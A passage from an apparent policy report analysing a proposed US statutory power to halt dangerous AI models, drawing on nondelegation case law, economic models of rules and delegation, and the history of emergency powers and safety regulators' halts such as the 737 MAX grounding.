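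Failed bills can make these arguments harder for the government. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court weighed against the Environmental Protection Agency the fact that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program. If the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act expire in January, a developer could cite them as evidence that members of Congress thought no existing law let officials halt a model. Bills that fail in one session are weak evidence, but the evidence would be stronger if Congress rejected the power again.

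Courts also apply the doctrine slowly. The tariffs had been in effect for about a year when the Court ruled, and the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review. A ruling that took as long would come far too late to affect a halt like the one in June.

### Who decides what the trigger means

Section 8 grants its power expressly, so the major questions doctrine should not threaten an ordinary order under it. Judges would still have to interpret the section's wording. Under *Chevron* (1984), they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

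Courts would therefore not defer to a Secretary who read "impending" to include harm several years away. The change can also help a statute survive. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research* notes that Kagan cited *Loper Bright* while reading the FCC's powers narrowly, and that narrow reading made the delegation acceptable. Judges could save section 8 in the same way, by requiring that the harm itself be close.

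*Loper Bright* gives courts much less control over the Secretary's view of the evidence. A judge could reject a factual finding only if it was arbitrary or capricious. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Court said that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Forecasts of what a new model will enable fit that description. Section 8 is therefore safer under Gorsuch's test the more it looks like fact-finding, but courts will also examine the Secretary's findings less closely.

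### Valid laws that remain open to objection

When the Court upholds a delegation, its ruling often reflects its view of what judges should decide more than its view of the statute. Kagan's opinion in *Gundy* quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the Court had "almost never felt qualified to second-guess Congress" on how much judgment to leave to officials. A ruling that upheld section 8 on that basis would leave the question to elected politicians without finding that Congress had answered it well.

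*Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943) shows that a delegation can be constitutional and still be used illegitimately. Congress had made it a crime to disobey certain military orders, and a general used that power to impose a night curfew on people of Japanese ancestry on the West Coast. Gordon Hirabayashi, an American student, argued that Congress had given away its legislative power. The Court unanimously rejected this argument and accepted the military's judgment that the danger was real. In 1987 an appeals court threw out his convictions because the government had concealed evidence that undermined its claim of necessity, not because the delegation was invalid. Congress apologized to Japanese Americans the following year.

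The test also does not require Congress's approval to be recent. Courts ask what Congress enacted, so the 1977 emergency law is as valid now as when it passed, although few of the members who voted for it are still in office. The Constitution does not require delegated powers to expire either, and since the Supreme Court ended legislative vetoes in 1983, a president can veto any bill that takes back a power. A power to halt models could therefore meet the standards set in every case from *The Brig Aurora* onward and remain in force after majorities in both chambers had voted to end it.

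## Formal models of rules, discretion and delegation

The US Constitution lets Congress give officials a great deal of discretion over AI, or very little. Economists and political scientists have used mathematics to study which serves a legislature better. They have found that fixed rules work better in some circumstances and discretion in others, so a drafter's choice depends on which circumstances a dangerous AI model would create.

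### Good plans that officials later abandon

Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that when people act on what they expect the government to do, an official who waits for the facts and then chooses the best response can do worse than one who has to follow a plan. The article was part of the work that won them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people knew that the government would never build levees there, they would stay away. But they know that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be worth the cost, so they build the houses, and then the government builds the levees. Because levees are the best choice once the houses exist, even a government that is far-sighted and clear about its goals would build them.

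The general proof covers two periods. Let *S* be the value of the outcome to society, *x*₁ and *x*₂ what people do in each period, and *π*₂ the policy in the second period. The best plan satisfies this condition:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The last term measures how the later policy changes what people do beforehand. An official who decides in the second period ignores it, because by then *x*₁ is in the past. Unless that term is zero, the official will depart from the best plan, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

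An AI model that many customers depend on could resemble the houses on the flood plain. Suppose a developer can spend $20 million before release on safeguards that would eliminate the model's $100 million of expected harm. After release, halting the model would cost customers $150 million. An official with discretion would leave the unsafe model online, because halting it would cost more than the expected harm. A developer that expected this could skip the safeguards and save $20 million.

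Suppose the law required officials to halt any model without the safeguards. A developer that believed the threat, and stood to lose more than $20 million from a halt, would pay for the safeguards. The total cost would fall from $100 million to $20 million, and no halt would take place. Time inconsistency is therefore a reason to mandate a halt where officials will face strong pressure to keep a model online. Partly for this reason, US banking law requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels.

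The benefit depends on whether the developer can avoid the trigger. A developer can always publish a safety report or give evaluators access, so failing to do so would be a suitable trigger. If no developer could foresee the trigger, a mandated halt would harm customers just as much without making anyone more careful beforehand.

Mistaken halts also reduce the benefit. In this example, the mandate would stop being worthwhile if it halted more than 53% of the models with proper safeguards. If the safeguards removed only half the expected harm, the limit would be 30%.

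A developer might also doubt that the government would carry out the threat. Congress would face the same $150 million loss as the official and could pass an exemption, but the threat is more credible because Congress would struggle to pass one within days. The greater risk is the official, who could avoid making the finding, as the State Department did after the coup in Egypt.

Kydland and Prescott's other simple example, patents, supports limits on the power to halt. Once an invention exists, society gains most if everyone can copy it immediately. But a government that always allowed this would get fewer inventions, so it commits to protecting them for a fixed period. Similarly, a government wants AI developers to look for dangerous capabilities and report them, but once a developer has reported one, an official may conclude that it is best to use the report as grounds for a halt. Developers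 that expect this have a reason to test less. A statute could reduce the problem by guaranteeing developers a fixed period to repair the flaws they report, unless serious harm is likely sooner.

### The cost of writing rules and applying standards

Kaplow compares rules and standards mainly by their costs. A good rule takes research to write but little effort to apply. A standard is easier to write, but companies have to work out what it requires of them, and officials and judges have to work it out again in each case. A rule is worth the extra research if people will apply it often. For rare and varied events, a standard usually costs less overall, because much of the research behind a rule would concern cases that never arise.

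Suppose a detailed rule about which AI models are too dangerous costs $30 million more to write than the words "imminent risk", but saves $2 million in expert and legal work on each decision. The rule would pay for itself after 15 decisions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. If five companies each trained two models a year, a licensing office would make 15 decisions in 18 months. An official who could only order halts might never make that many. Kaplow's reasoning therefore supports more detailed rules for licensing than for emergency orders.

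However, the number of orders understates how often people use a standard, because before every release a developer has to guess whether an official might see an imminent risk, even if no order follows. The arithmetic also leaves out time. Officials can do the research for a rule before an emergency, while applying a standard during one may take days they do not have. But a rule that needs rewriting every year would have to save its drafting cost each year, which in this example would take 15 decisions a year.

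Kaplow also separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. The common complaint that rules catch the wrong cases may come from comparing a crude rule with a standard that lets a judge consider everything. A rule can also depend on many facts. One that combined computing power, test results and the number of users would produce fewer mistakes than a computing threshold alone, though it would cost more to write.

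Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting mostly with broad principles for developers' duties and adding more specific rules over time. They reason that nobody yet understands the risks well, and that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed requirements. They want regulators and outside parties to watch closely how companies comply, and they call for governments to build expertise urgently.

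Their advice assumes that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, which is more plausible for a safety duty than for a power to halt. A company unsure what a duty requires can ask its regulator, hire lawyers or take extra precautions. But under a power to halt, a company that misjudges what an official will call an imminent risk may lose its main product overnight, and so may customers who had no part in the decision.

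### When a legislature gains from delegating

The economist Bengt Holmström introduced a formal treatment of delegation in 1977 and wrote about it in *On The Theory of Delegation*. In this approach, a legislature does not know which response will be best. An official will know, but has slightly different goals. The legislature cannot pay the official for good decisions, so its only control is choosing which responses to permit.

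Suppose the best response to a dangerous AI model lies between −3 (leaving it alone) and 3 (a long worldwide halt), with every value equally likely. The legislature's loss is the square of the gap between the official's response and the best one, so an error of 2 causes four times the loss of an error of 1.

If the statute fixes the response at 0, the average loss is 3. An official who knows the best response but always chooses one point too high causes a loss of 1 in every case. Full discretion is therefore better than the fixed rule.

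The legislature can reduce the average loss further by capping the response at 2. Two-thirds of the time, the best response is below 1, so the cap has no effect and the loss is still 1. In the remaining third, the official chooses 2, which is at most 1 away from the best response, and the loss averages one-third. The overall average loss is (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 1/3), or about 0.78.

An official with a bias of 2 causes a loss of 4 under full discretion, which is worse than the fixed rule. But a cap of 1 reduces the average loss to 2.22, so limited discretion is better than either full discretion or the fixed rule.

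| Official's bias | Loss with full discretion | Best cap | Loss with that cap | Loss with a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None needed | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.78 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.22 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

With a bias of 3, the best cap makes the official choose 0 every time, so the legislature gains nothing by delegating. Greater disagreement between the two therefore weakens the case for delegation. The case is also weaker when there is less uncertainty about the best response. If that response could only lie between −1 and 1, the legislature would lose about 0.33 on average under a fixed rule, but would still lose 1 if it gave full discretion to the official with a bias of 1.

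Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary choose almost any response, from limits on a few users to a complete halt. That would suit a Congress that expected every future Secretary to share its view of the risks. A Congress less sure of this could cap the response, for example by letting the Secretary block new users immediately but requiring a vote to cut off existing users for more than 45 days.

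#### How much the example depends on its assumptions

Squared error treats an excessive response and an inadequate one as equally bad. Many people would think it far worse to let a catastrophe happen than to halt a safe model. If inadequate responses counted more than five times as heavily as excessive ones, giving the official with a bias of 1 full discretion would be better than imposing a cap of 2. A cap of 3, the strictest response that any case could need, would still help. It would lower the loss from 1 to about 0.89 without ever forcing the official to do too little.

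An official who favors the AI industry might instead be too lenient. The example then works in reverse, and the legislature should set a minimum response. A mandated halt is an extreme minimum.

Legislators may not know how biased a future official will be. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, found that a delegator who dislikes large errors strongly enough should give every agent the same cap. A delegator who dislikes them less may do better to offer a choice of terms, so that agents with different preferences pick different ones. The single cap seems to fit AI better, because a large error could kill many people or take a widely used service offline. But a cap does not constrain an official who is too lenient, so a statute might also need a minimum.

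The example also assumes that the official knows the best response. An official with a bias of 1 and no information would choose 1 every time, with an average loss of 4, which is worse than the fixed rule. A cap of 2 would not help. Congress should therefore hesitate to give broad discretion to an office that lacks the staff to test AI models.

#### How Congress has delegated in practice

Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, apply similar reasoning to Congress. They compare its choice to delegate with a company's choice to make a part or buy it. Writing a law's details in committee takes time and expertise, and members tend to add benefits for their own districts. Delegating avoids some of these problems, but the agency may pursue its own aims. They predict that Congress will delegate more on complex subjects and less when the other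 party holds the presidency.

They tested these predictions on 257 important laws from 1947 to 1992 and found that Congress did grant less discretion under divided government. On average, 28% of a law's major provisions delegated power to the executive. Half the laws put time limits on that power, and 55% required reports. An AI law with a sunset and regular reporting would therefore be ordinary.

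They contrast airline safety with taxes. Congress readily delegates airline safety because the subject is technical, crashes are easy to notice, and both Congress and the executive branch want fewer of them. It writes tax law in detail because members gain politically from giving particular industries tax breaks.

A power to halt AI models has something in common with both. It requires technical expertise, and nobody in either branch wants mass casualties. But an official who can exempt chosen companies or customers from a halt can give valuable favors. In January 2027 a Democratic House will face a Republican president, so this theory predicts that Congress will offer less discretion than it would if one party controlled both branches, even though AI's complexity is a reason to offer more.

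### Compute thresholds and "imminent risk"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) identifies several strengths of rules based on training computation. Developers can measure it by fairly well-established methods and estimate it before they build a model, and the operators of the computing facilities may be able to verify the figure. An official would therefore find it hard to claim that a small model was above the threshold.

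Training computation predicts danger poorly, partly because it does not reflect how widely people use a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that gains in efficiency also make any fixed threshold outdated. If the computation needed for a given performance halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, far below a threshold fixed at 10²⁶. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that thresholds don't count the computation a model uses after training, which can also make it more capable.

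A law could instead define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes general-purpose systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. This definition keeps up with the technology, but somebody has to choose the tests, and a company cannot be sure before training whether its model will qualify.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a computation threshold as the main trigger for a pause in AI development, because capability tests can miss unknown risks. It would use the tests to adjust the threshold and let regulators revise it quickly. This approach makes sense for stopping all very large training runs, but it would work badly for halting one dangerous model, because every safe model trained with as much computation would also be over the threshold. If regulators could lower the threshold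 at will, they would also regain much of the discretion that a fixed threshold takes away.

Kaplow's reasoning suggests using a threshold that is easy to apply and verify to decide which developers must test their models and report on them, because officials have to make that decision often. It also suggests using a standard to decide whether to halt a model, because those decisions will be rare and each case will differ. The California report similarly concludes that thresholds may work best as an initial filter. Section 8 and the EU's AI Act already divide decisions in roughly this way.

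The other results suggest adding a cap on how severe an order can be, and a mandated halt for developers that keep evaluators out.

### Findings nobody can check, and triggers companies can avoid

In Holmström's approach, only the official knows the facts. If a statute allows a strong measure only when the risk is high, an official who wants that measure can report a high risk. A trigger that nobody can check therefore adds no limit, and the legislature controls only the list of permitted measures. The worked example leaves out judges, evaluators and whistleblowers, who can make false findings harder to sustain. They are especially important when the trigger is "imminent risk", because dishonesty is difficult to prove when an honest prediction can also turn out wrong.

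The example also leaves out that AI companies can change their behavior once they know the trigger. Under a computing threshold, a company might plan its training to stay just below the limit. Under a standard, it might avoid tests whose results could become evidence against it, or make its model so essential to customers that officials hesitate to act. Congress could respond by requiring certain tests and making refusal to run them a separate trigger.

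A further simplification is that the legislature has one set of aims. But as Epstein and O'Halloran point out, the House, the Senate and the president must usually agree before they can overturn an agency's decision. An agency can move policy away from what the three originally agreed on, as long as at least one of them prefers the new result. An order could therefore depart somewhat from the statute's purpose without prompting a new law.

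These calculations leave out legitimacy. The "loss" in the worked example is the legislature's, so it includes harm to a hospital or a foreign user only if legislators care about that harm. A secret order gets the same score as one issued with reasons if both impose the same restriction. An official's decision can therefore reduce the legislature's loss even if the official had no right to make it.

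A precise statute can also leave important choices to the companies it affects. Epstein and O'Halloran cite the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930, in which Congress wrote detailed rates into law after letting the industries that would benefit do much of the work on the numbers. If AI companies similarly supplied the computing threshold for a new statute, officials would have little discretion, but the companies would have made the most important choice.

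## How governments have used standing emergency powers

The formal models deal mainly with when a legislature should grant a broad power, and much less with whether it can later take that power back. In the United States, Congress has usually failed to take powers back unless the president agreed. In Britain and Canada, an emergency power lapses within weeks unless Parliament votes to keep it.

### The reviews that Congress stopped holding

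In the early 1970s the Senate created a committee to study ending the national emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950, which it believed was the only one in force. The committee found three more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). The oldest was Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, as Little recounts for History.com. In 1976 Congress passed the National Emergencies Act, which ended the old emergencies and set rules for new ones.

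Under the U.S. National Emergencies Act, a president who declares an emergency can use powers in other statutes. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) cites a count of more than 130 such provisions, covering subjects such as bank accounts and domestic transportation. The Act does not define "national emergency" (The Bulwark, *Reining in Rogue Presidents*). An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

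The Act also required each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency. Representative Romano Mazzoli said in the debate that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with emergencies. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reviewed the emergency over Iran twice in 1980. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress or its committees discussing an end to any emergency again until 2005 or later. Both chambers now seem to treat the six-month meetings as optional, which they can do because an emergency continues whether or not they meet.

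### How Congress lost its veto

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber but not the president's signature. Lawyers call this kind of control a legislative veto.

The Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had suspended Jagdish Chadha's deportation, and the House voted on its own to cancel the suspension, as immigration law allowed. The Court held that Congress can change a person's legal position only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The House's vote met neither requirement. A concurrent resolution to end an emergency also fails this test because it passes both chambers but isn't presented to the president.

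Justice Byron White warned in dissent that the ruling would invalidate nearly 200 statutory provisions. He argued that without the legislative veto, Congress would have to either write hopelessly detailed laws or give up its lawmaking role to the executive. In 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution to end an emergency. The president can veto that resolution, so ending an emergency against the president's wishes takes two-thirds of each chamber, a majority that *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) calls "effectively insurmountable".

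In early 2019, President Trump asked Congress for $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border, and Congress approved $1.375 billion for barriers. On February 15 he declared an emergency, which the administration later used to redirect $3.6 billion from military construction. The House voted 245–182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59–41, with 12 Republican senators in favor. Those votes would have ended it under the original National Emergencies Act, but by 2019 a president could veto the resolution. Trump did, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Both chambers passed a second resolution in September. He vetoed that one too, and the Senate fell seven votes short.

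The emergency ended only when President Biden took office in January 2021. Trump reinstated it on his first day back in office, in 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*.

By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. Biden signed that resolution, which ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before his administration had planned to end it.

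### Emergencies that became ordinary policy

*National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019) reported that 30 national emergencies were in effect in February 2019. On November 5, 2026, there were 51. That day the president sent Congress notices renewing four of them, including the Iran emergency, which dates from November 1979. The House met for two minutes and the Senate for 29 seconds, according to *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026).

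The age of these emergencies is weak evidence of abuse. More than 80 of the 91 that the Brennan Center lists through June 2026 involve the 1977 law on economic sanctions, and Congress supports many of those sanctions. The Iran emergency has lasted partly because few members of Congress want to lift the restrictions that depend on it. But presidents now routinely use a power meant for crises to carry out foreign policy that Congress could have authorized through ordinary legislation. Orders against AI models could similarly become a permanent list of bans, each renewed because nobody wanted to take responsibility for lifting it.

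Until recently, presidents used the other emergency powers more sparingly. Diamond calculates that Trump's second administration is on pace to issue six and a half times as many emergency orders outside the sanctions law as presidents issued in an average term this century. The figure is rough because it counts orders and proclamations containing the word "emergency" and leaves out what agencies do on their own.

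One of these orders declared an energy emergency on the grounds that the country produced too little power. Agencies used it to keep coal plants open while the administration tried to block wind projects. The president also used it to waive limits on his powers under the Defense Production Act, a waiver that requires only a declared emergency. *Partisan Emergencies* (Glass, 2025) describes the wider problem of presidents declaring emergencies despite serious disagreement about whether one exists. Glass notes that Democrats also urged Biden to declare an emergency over climate change.

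Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has a narrower trigger than a national emergency declaration. A developer could also challenge each renewal of a halt in court, whereas courts often decline to review emergency declarations because they consider them political questions. But Congress would have as much trouble ending a halt as it had ending the border emergency.

In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) argues that presidents have too often tried to treat these powers as unlimited. Somin and a fellow legal scholar, Joshua Braver, would end each national emergency after 10 to 14 days unless Congress passed a law to continue it, which is close to the period Ackerman proposed. The Brennan Center would allow 30 days. Either reform would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority to override a veto, so Congress would find it much easier to write such a limit into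 a new AI power than to add it later.

### An authorization that outgrew its purpose

Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed an authorization for the use of military force. It let the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those he determined had planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or harbored those responsible. The Senate voted 98–0 and the House 420–1. The White House had first asked for power to prevent any future terrorism, but Congress refused. The authorization does not name any group or country, and it has no end date.

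Presidents later applied the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force to "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, a phrase that does not appear in the text. One was al-Shabaab in Somalia, which emerged as a separate group only in the mid-2000s. In 2014 the Obama administration applied the authorization to Islamic State, which had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq but was by then fighting al-Qaeda. By 2016, presidents had cited the authorization for deployments, detentions or other military action in 14 countries, according to a Congressional Research Service count that year.

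Defenders argue that a law against a terrorist network has to cover its successors, or the network could escape it by changing its name. That is reasonable for a renamed group but much weaker for a rival of the original enemy. Defenders also point out that Congress kept funding the campaigns. This proves little, because a member who doubts that a war is lawful may still be unwilling to cut off money for troops already fighting it.

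The trigger was fairly specific because it required a link to a single event, but the president decided whether that link existed. Few people could challenge his decision in court. When Nathan Smith, an Army captain, argued in 2016 that Congress had not authorized the campaign against Islamic State, a federal judge dismissed the case without ruling on that argument.

A halt order could spread similarly through section 8's clause on later models trained on a halted model's outputs. A developer would have a better chance than Smith of getting a ruling, since the order would directly restrict its business. Congress could also require a separate finding that each later model is dangerous.

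### Emergency lending and deposit guarantees

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lend to businesses outside the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Congress added it in 1932. The Fed had made 123 of these loans by 1936, worth about $1.5 million in total, and made no more until 2008.

On September 15, 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, and the government took a 79.9% stake in the company. Fed officials later said they had no legal authority to save Lehman because the bank lacked adequate collateral. The economist Laurence Ball disputes this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018). Officials refused one rescue and approved another within two days under the same vague law, and outsiders could not easily tell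 whether the law or the officials' preferences explained the difference.

Courts did not settle the matter either. AIG's former largest shareholder, Starr International, sued over the stake. *Clarity Before Crisis* (Menon, 2026) recounts that a federal court in New York deferred to the Fed. In 2015 a judge on the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Fed had no authority to take the stake, but awarded no damages because the shareholders would probably have lost everything without the loan. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2017, holding that the claim belonged to AIG, not Starr.

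Congress narrowed the Federal Reserve's emergency lending power in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Fed may now lend only through programs with broad eligibility, so it can no longer design a loan to rescue a single company. It may not lend to insolvent borrowers, needs the Treasury secretary's approval, and must report to Congress within a week. These limits did not prevent a fast response to the pandemic in 2020, when the Fed opened several lending programs within weeks. But Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who led the government's response in 2008, warn in *Firefighting* (2019) that Congress removed tools that officials may need in the next crisis. The 2020 response doesn't show whether they are right, because the problem then was a shortage of credit across the economy, not the collapse of one huge firm.

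A second financial power is the systemic risk exception. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) normally has to deal with a failed bank in whatever way costs its insurance fund least, which can leave customers with losses on deposits above $250,000. The exception lets it set that rule aside if following it would have "serious adverse effects" on the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's must recommend this, and the Treasury secretary must agree after consulting the president.

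Officials used the exception in March 2023. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on a Thursday, regulators closed it on Friday, and on Sunday the government guaranteed all deposits there and at Signature Bank. The FDIC later put the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors at about $16 billion and charged it to other banks. Although three institutions had to agree, they acted within a weekend. Under section 8, by contrast, the Commerce Secretary could act alone.

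Critics doubted that the failure of the country's sixteenth-largest bank threatened the whole financial system. Officials answered that panic could spread to similar banks, but nobody could test that prediction once the guarantee was in place. If a halt prevented an AI attack, people could likewise doubt that it had been necessary.

### Clear statutes or stricter courts

Saffarini (2025), in *Judicial Review of Emergency Powers in Banking and Financial Regulation*, argues that courts should do more to restrain officials, and that financial regulators have used emergency powers routinely, or when there was no real emergency. Banks that expect a rescue take larger risks, so each unnecessary use makes the next crisis more likely. If regulators knew that a judge might rule against them, they would save these powers for real crises. The Supreme Court's decision to stop deferring to agencies on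 what statutes mean makes that threat more credible.

Menon replies that courts are too slow, because a delay of a day or two can turn a bank run into a collapse, and that judges lack expertise in fast-moving markets. The threat of court review could also make an official who is unsure of the law hesitate in a real emergency. Menon would instead have Congress write "legible emergency powers", which state the facts that trigger them, limit the tools an official may use, and require transparency from the moment officials act. Officials would lose some flexibility but could be confident that they were acting within the law.

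Menon offers the Stafford Act, the main US disaster relief law, as a model. Before declaring a major disaster, the president must find that an event such as a hurricane or earthquake has caused damage serious enough to warrant federal aid. The example is weaker than it looks because the Act lets the president determine how much damage is enough, and it defines an "emergency" as any occasion when the president determines that federal help is needed. The Act also mainly provides aid, so few people have reason to object to loose conditions for using it. A list of known disasters would suit AI poorly, because the most dangerous model may do something that no legislator thought to list.

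Section 8 has some of what Menon wants, such as a definition of the danger and written reasons. But it hardly limits which measures the Secretary can choose, and it doesn't require provisional orders to be published, although Menon thinks transparency should begin at that stage.

The two proposals are less opposed than they sound, since Menon accepts that a clear trigger makes court review more effective. The evidence on whether courts can act quickly enough is mixed. The AIG litigation and the June halt of Fable 5 both support Menon, because no court settled in time whether either action was lawful. But Diamond reports that five courts blocked the administration's attempt to halt construction of offshore wind farms, despite its claim that national security required the halt. Judges can evidently stop an order in time if the law lets them hear the case early.

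The Supreme Court has also read emergency statutes narrowly under presidents of both parties, most recently in the 2026 tariff case. In a post on the regulation blog Notice & Comment, the legal scholar Elena Chachko proposes that courts presume a broad emergency law grants no new power over a subject that a more specific statute already covers. If courts did this, an AI statute with strict limits would make it harder for officials to halt a model under an older, looser law.

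### Powers that lapse without a vote

In Britain, ministers need Parliament's approval to keep using emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. They can make emergency regulations immediately if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and the need is urgent. They must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days after that unless both chambers approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers may make new ones. The measures must be proportionate, and ministers cannot use them to ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act.

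The British government did not use the 2004 Act's emergency powers in the COVID-19 pandemic, and no earlier government had used them. It imposed the first lockdown in England under a 1984 public health law, which let it act first and seek Parliament's approval within 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks. The lockdown regulations took effect on March 26, 2020, and the House of Commons did not debate them until May 4. Ministers said the 2004 Act was for sudden emergencies and that they had other laws available. Their choice may have been lawful and sensible, but it meant that the 2004 Act's stricter safeguards did not apply to the most severe restrictions in decades.

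The Coronavirus Act 2020 required UK ministers to ask the House of Commons every six months whether the Act's temporary powers should continue, and the powers would have ended if members had voted no. The Commons voted to keep them by 330–24 in September 2020 and 484–76 in March 2021. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 set the same interval, but the British votes actually took place because the government needed them to keep its powers. The large majorities suggest that the votes did little to restrain ministers, who normally control the Commons.

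Canada used a similar statute, the Emergencies Act, on February 14, 2022, when its government declared an emergency over protests by truckers who had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. The Act requires the government to seek Parliament's approval within seven sitting days. The House of Commons approved the declaration by 185 votes to 151 on February 21, and the government ended the emergency two days later, while the Senate was still debating it. A public inquiry, which the Act also requires, concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold, but a federal judge concluded in 2024 that it had not. The Act's definition of an emergency therefore didn't settle whether the protests qualified, but the emergency lasted only nine days.

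### Studies across many countries

Lührmann and Rooney, in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode while a state of emergency was in force. States of emergency may not cause all of this difference, because a war or economic collapse can both lead to a declaration and damage democracy directly, and leaders who want more power may declare emergencies more often.

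Nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Emergencies* (2022). They found that harm to human rights was greater where an emergency was easier to declare. Natural disasters of a given severity also killed more people where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this, and they think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The finding is at least evidence against assuming that broader powers save more lives.

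Both studies are about powers over a whole society, such as detaining people or banning protests. An order against one AI model is much narrower, so the studies' numbers cannot be used to predict how often officials would abuse such orders.

### Which limits seemed to work

The Canadian emergency was the shortest of these cases, and its statute required the government to win a vote to continue it. The US emergencies, which the president can renew alone, have often lasted for decades. This fits the idea that a power should lapse unless the legislature acts, but the protests in Ottawa had also ended by the time the government gave up its powers, while the dispute with Iran has continued since 1979. A parliamentary government can usually win such a vote, but a hostile US Congress may let a justified halt expire.

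Requiring several institutions to agree may also have encouraged restraint. Officials have used the systemic risk exception only in the crisis of 2008–09 and in 2023, but dangerous bank runs are rare, so officials might have used a looser power just as seldom. A sunset clause can have little effect if legislators renew the law by habit. Menon cites the Patriot Act, a surveillance law from 2001. Congress made most of its temporary powers permanent, though a few lapsed in 2020 when Congress and the president could not agree.

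There are too few cases to separate the effect of one clause from the effects of the country, the crisis and the people in office. Restraint is also not enough for a halt power, because officials who never use it may be missing real dangers. The British case, in which ministers openly chose between two laws, supports a more limited conclusion: officials may use a looser statute if a strict one leaves it available. The limits in an AI law would therefore depend heavily on a clause like the FRONTIER Act's, which closes off other legal routes.

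## How safety regulators halt aircraft, reactors, banks and markets

National emergency laws can apply to almost anything, but some US laws let officials stop only one kind of product or activity, for technical reasons. An AI law would be closer to these narrower laws. Amodei compared his proposed regulator to the FAA, which acts under one of them.

| What stops | Trigger | Who decides | Time taken | How the halt ends |
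|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Boeing 737 MAX (2019) | An emergency in air safety | The head of the FAA | Three days after a second crash | The FAA lifted it after 20 months |
| The Peach Bottom nuclear plant (1987) | A danger to public health or safety, or a willful violation | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Seven days after a tip | The commissioners voted to lift it after two years |
| A failing bank | Capital at or below 2% of assets | The bank's regulator, which must act | Up to 90 days | Usually the bank closes for good |
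| US stock trading | A one-day fall of 7%, 13% or 20% | Nobody, because the halt is automatic | Almost none | After 15 minutes, or the next trading day for a 20% fall |

### The 737 MAX

The FAA's administrator can issue an order that takes effect immediately after determining that "an emergency exists related to safety in air commerce". This trigger is much vaguer than the one in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, but the FAA still used it late.

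On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA let the plane keep flying and issued a directive that pointed pilots to existing procedures, according to a committee memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). In January 2019, it began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down. FAA engineers had not fully understood MCAS before the crash, according to an Inspector General's report described in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The FAA's own report found that Boeing's information was too unclear and incomplete for an independent reviewer to understand how the software worked. Managers were still reviewing that report on March 10, when another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

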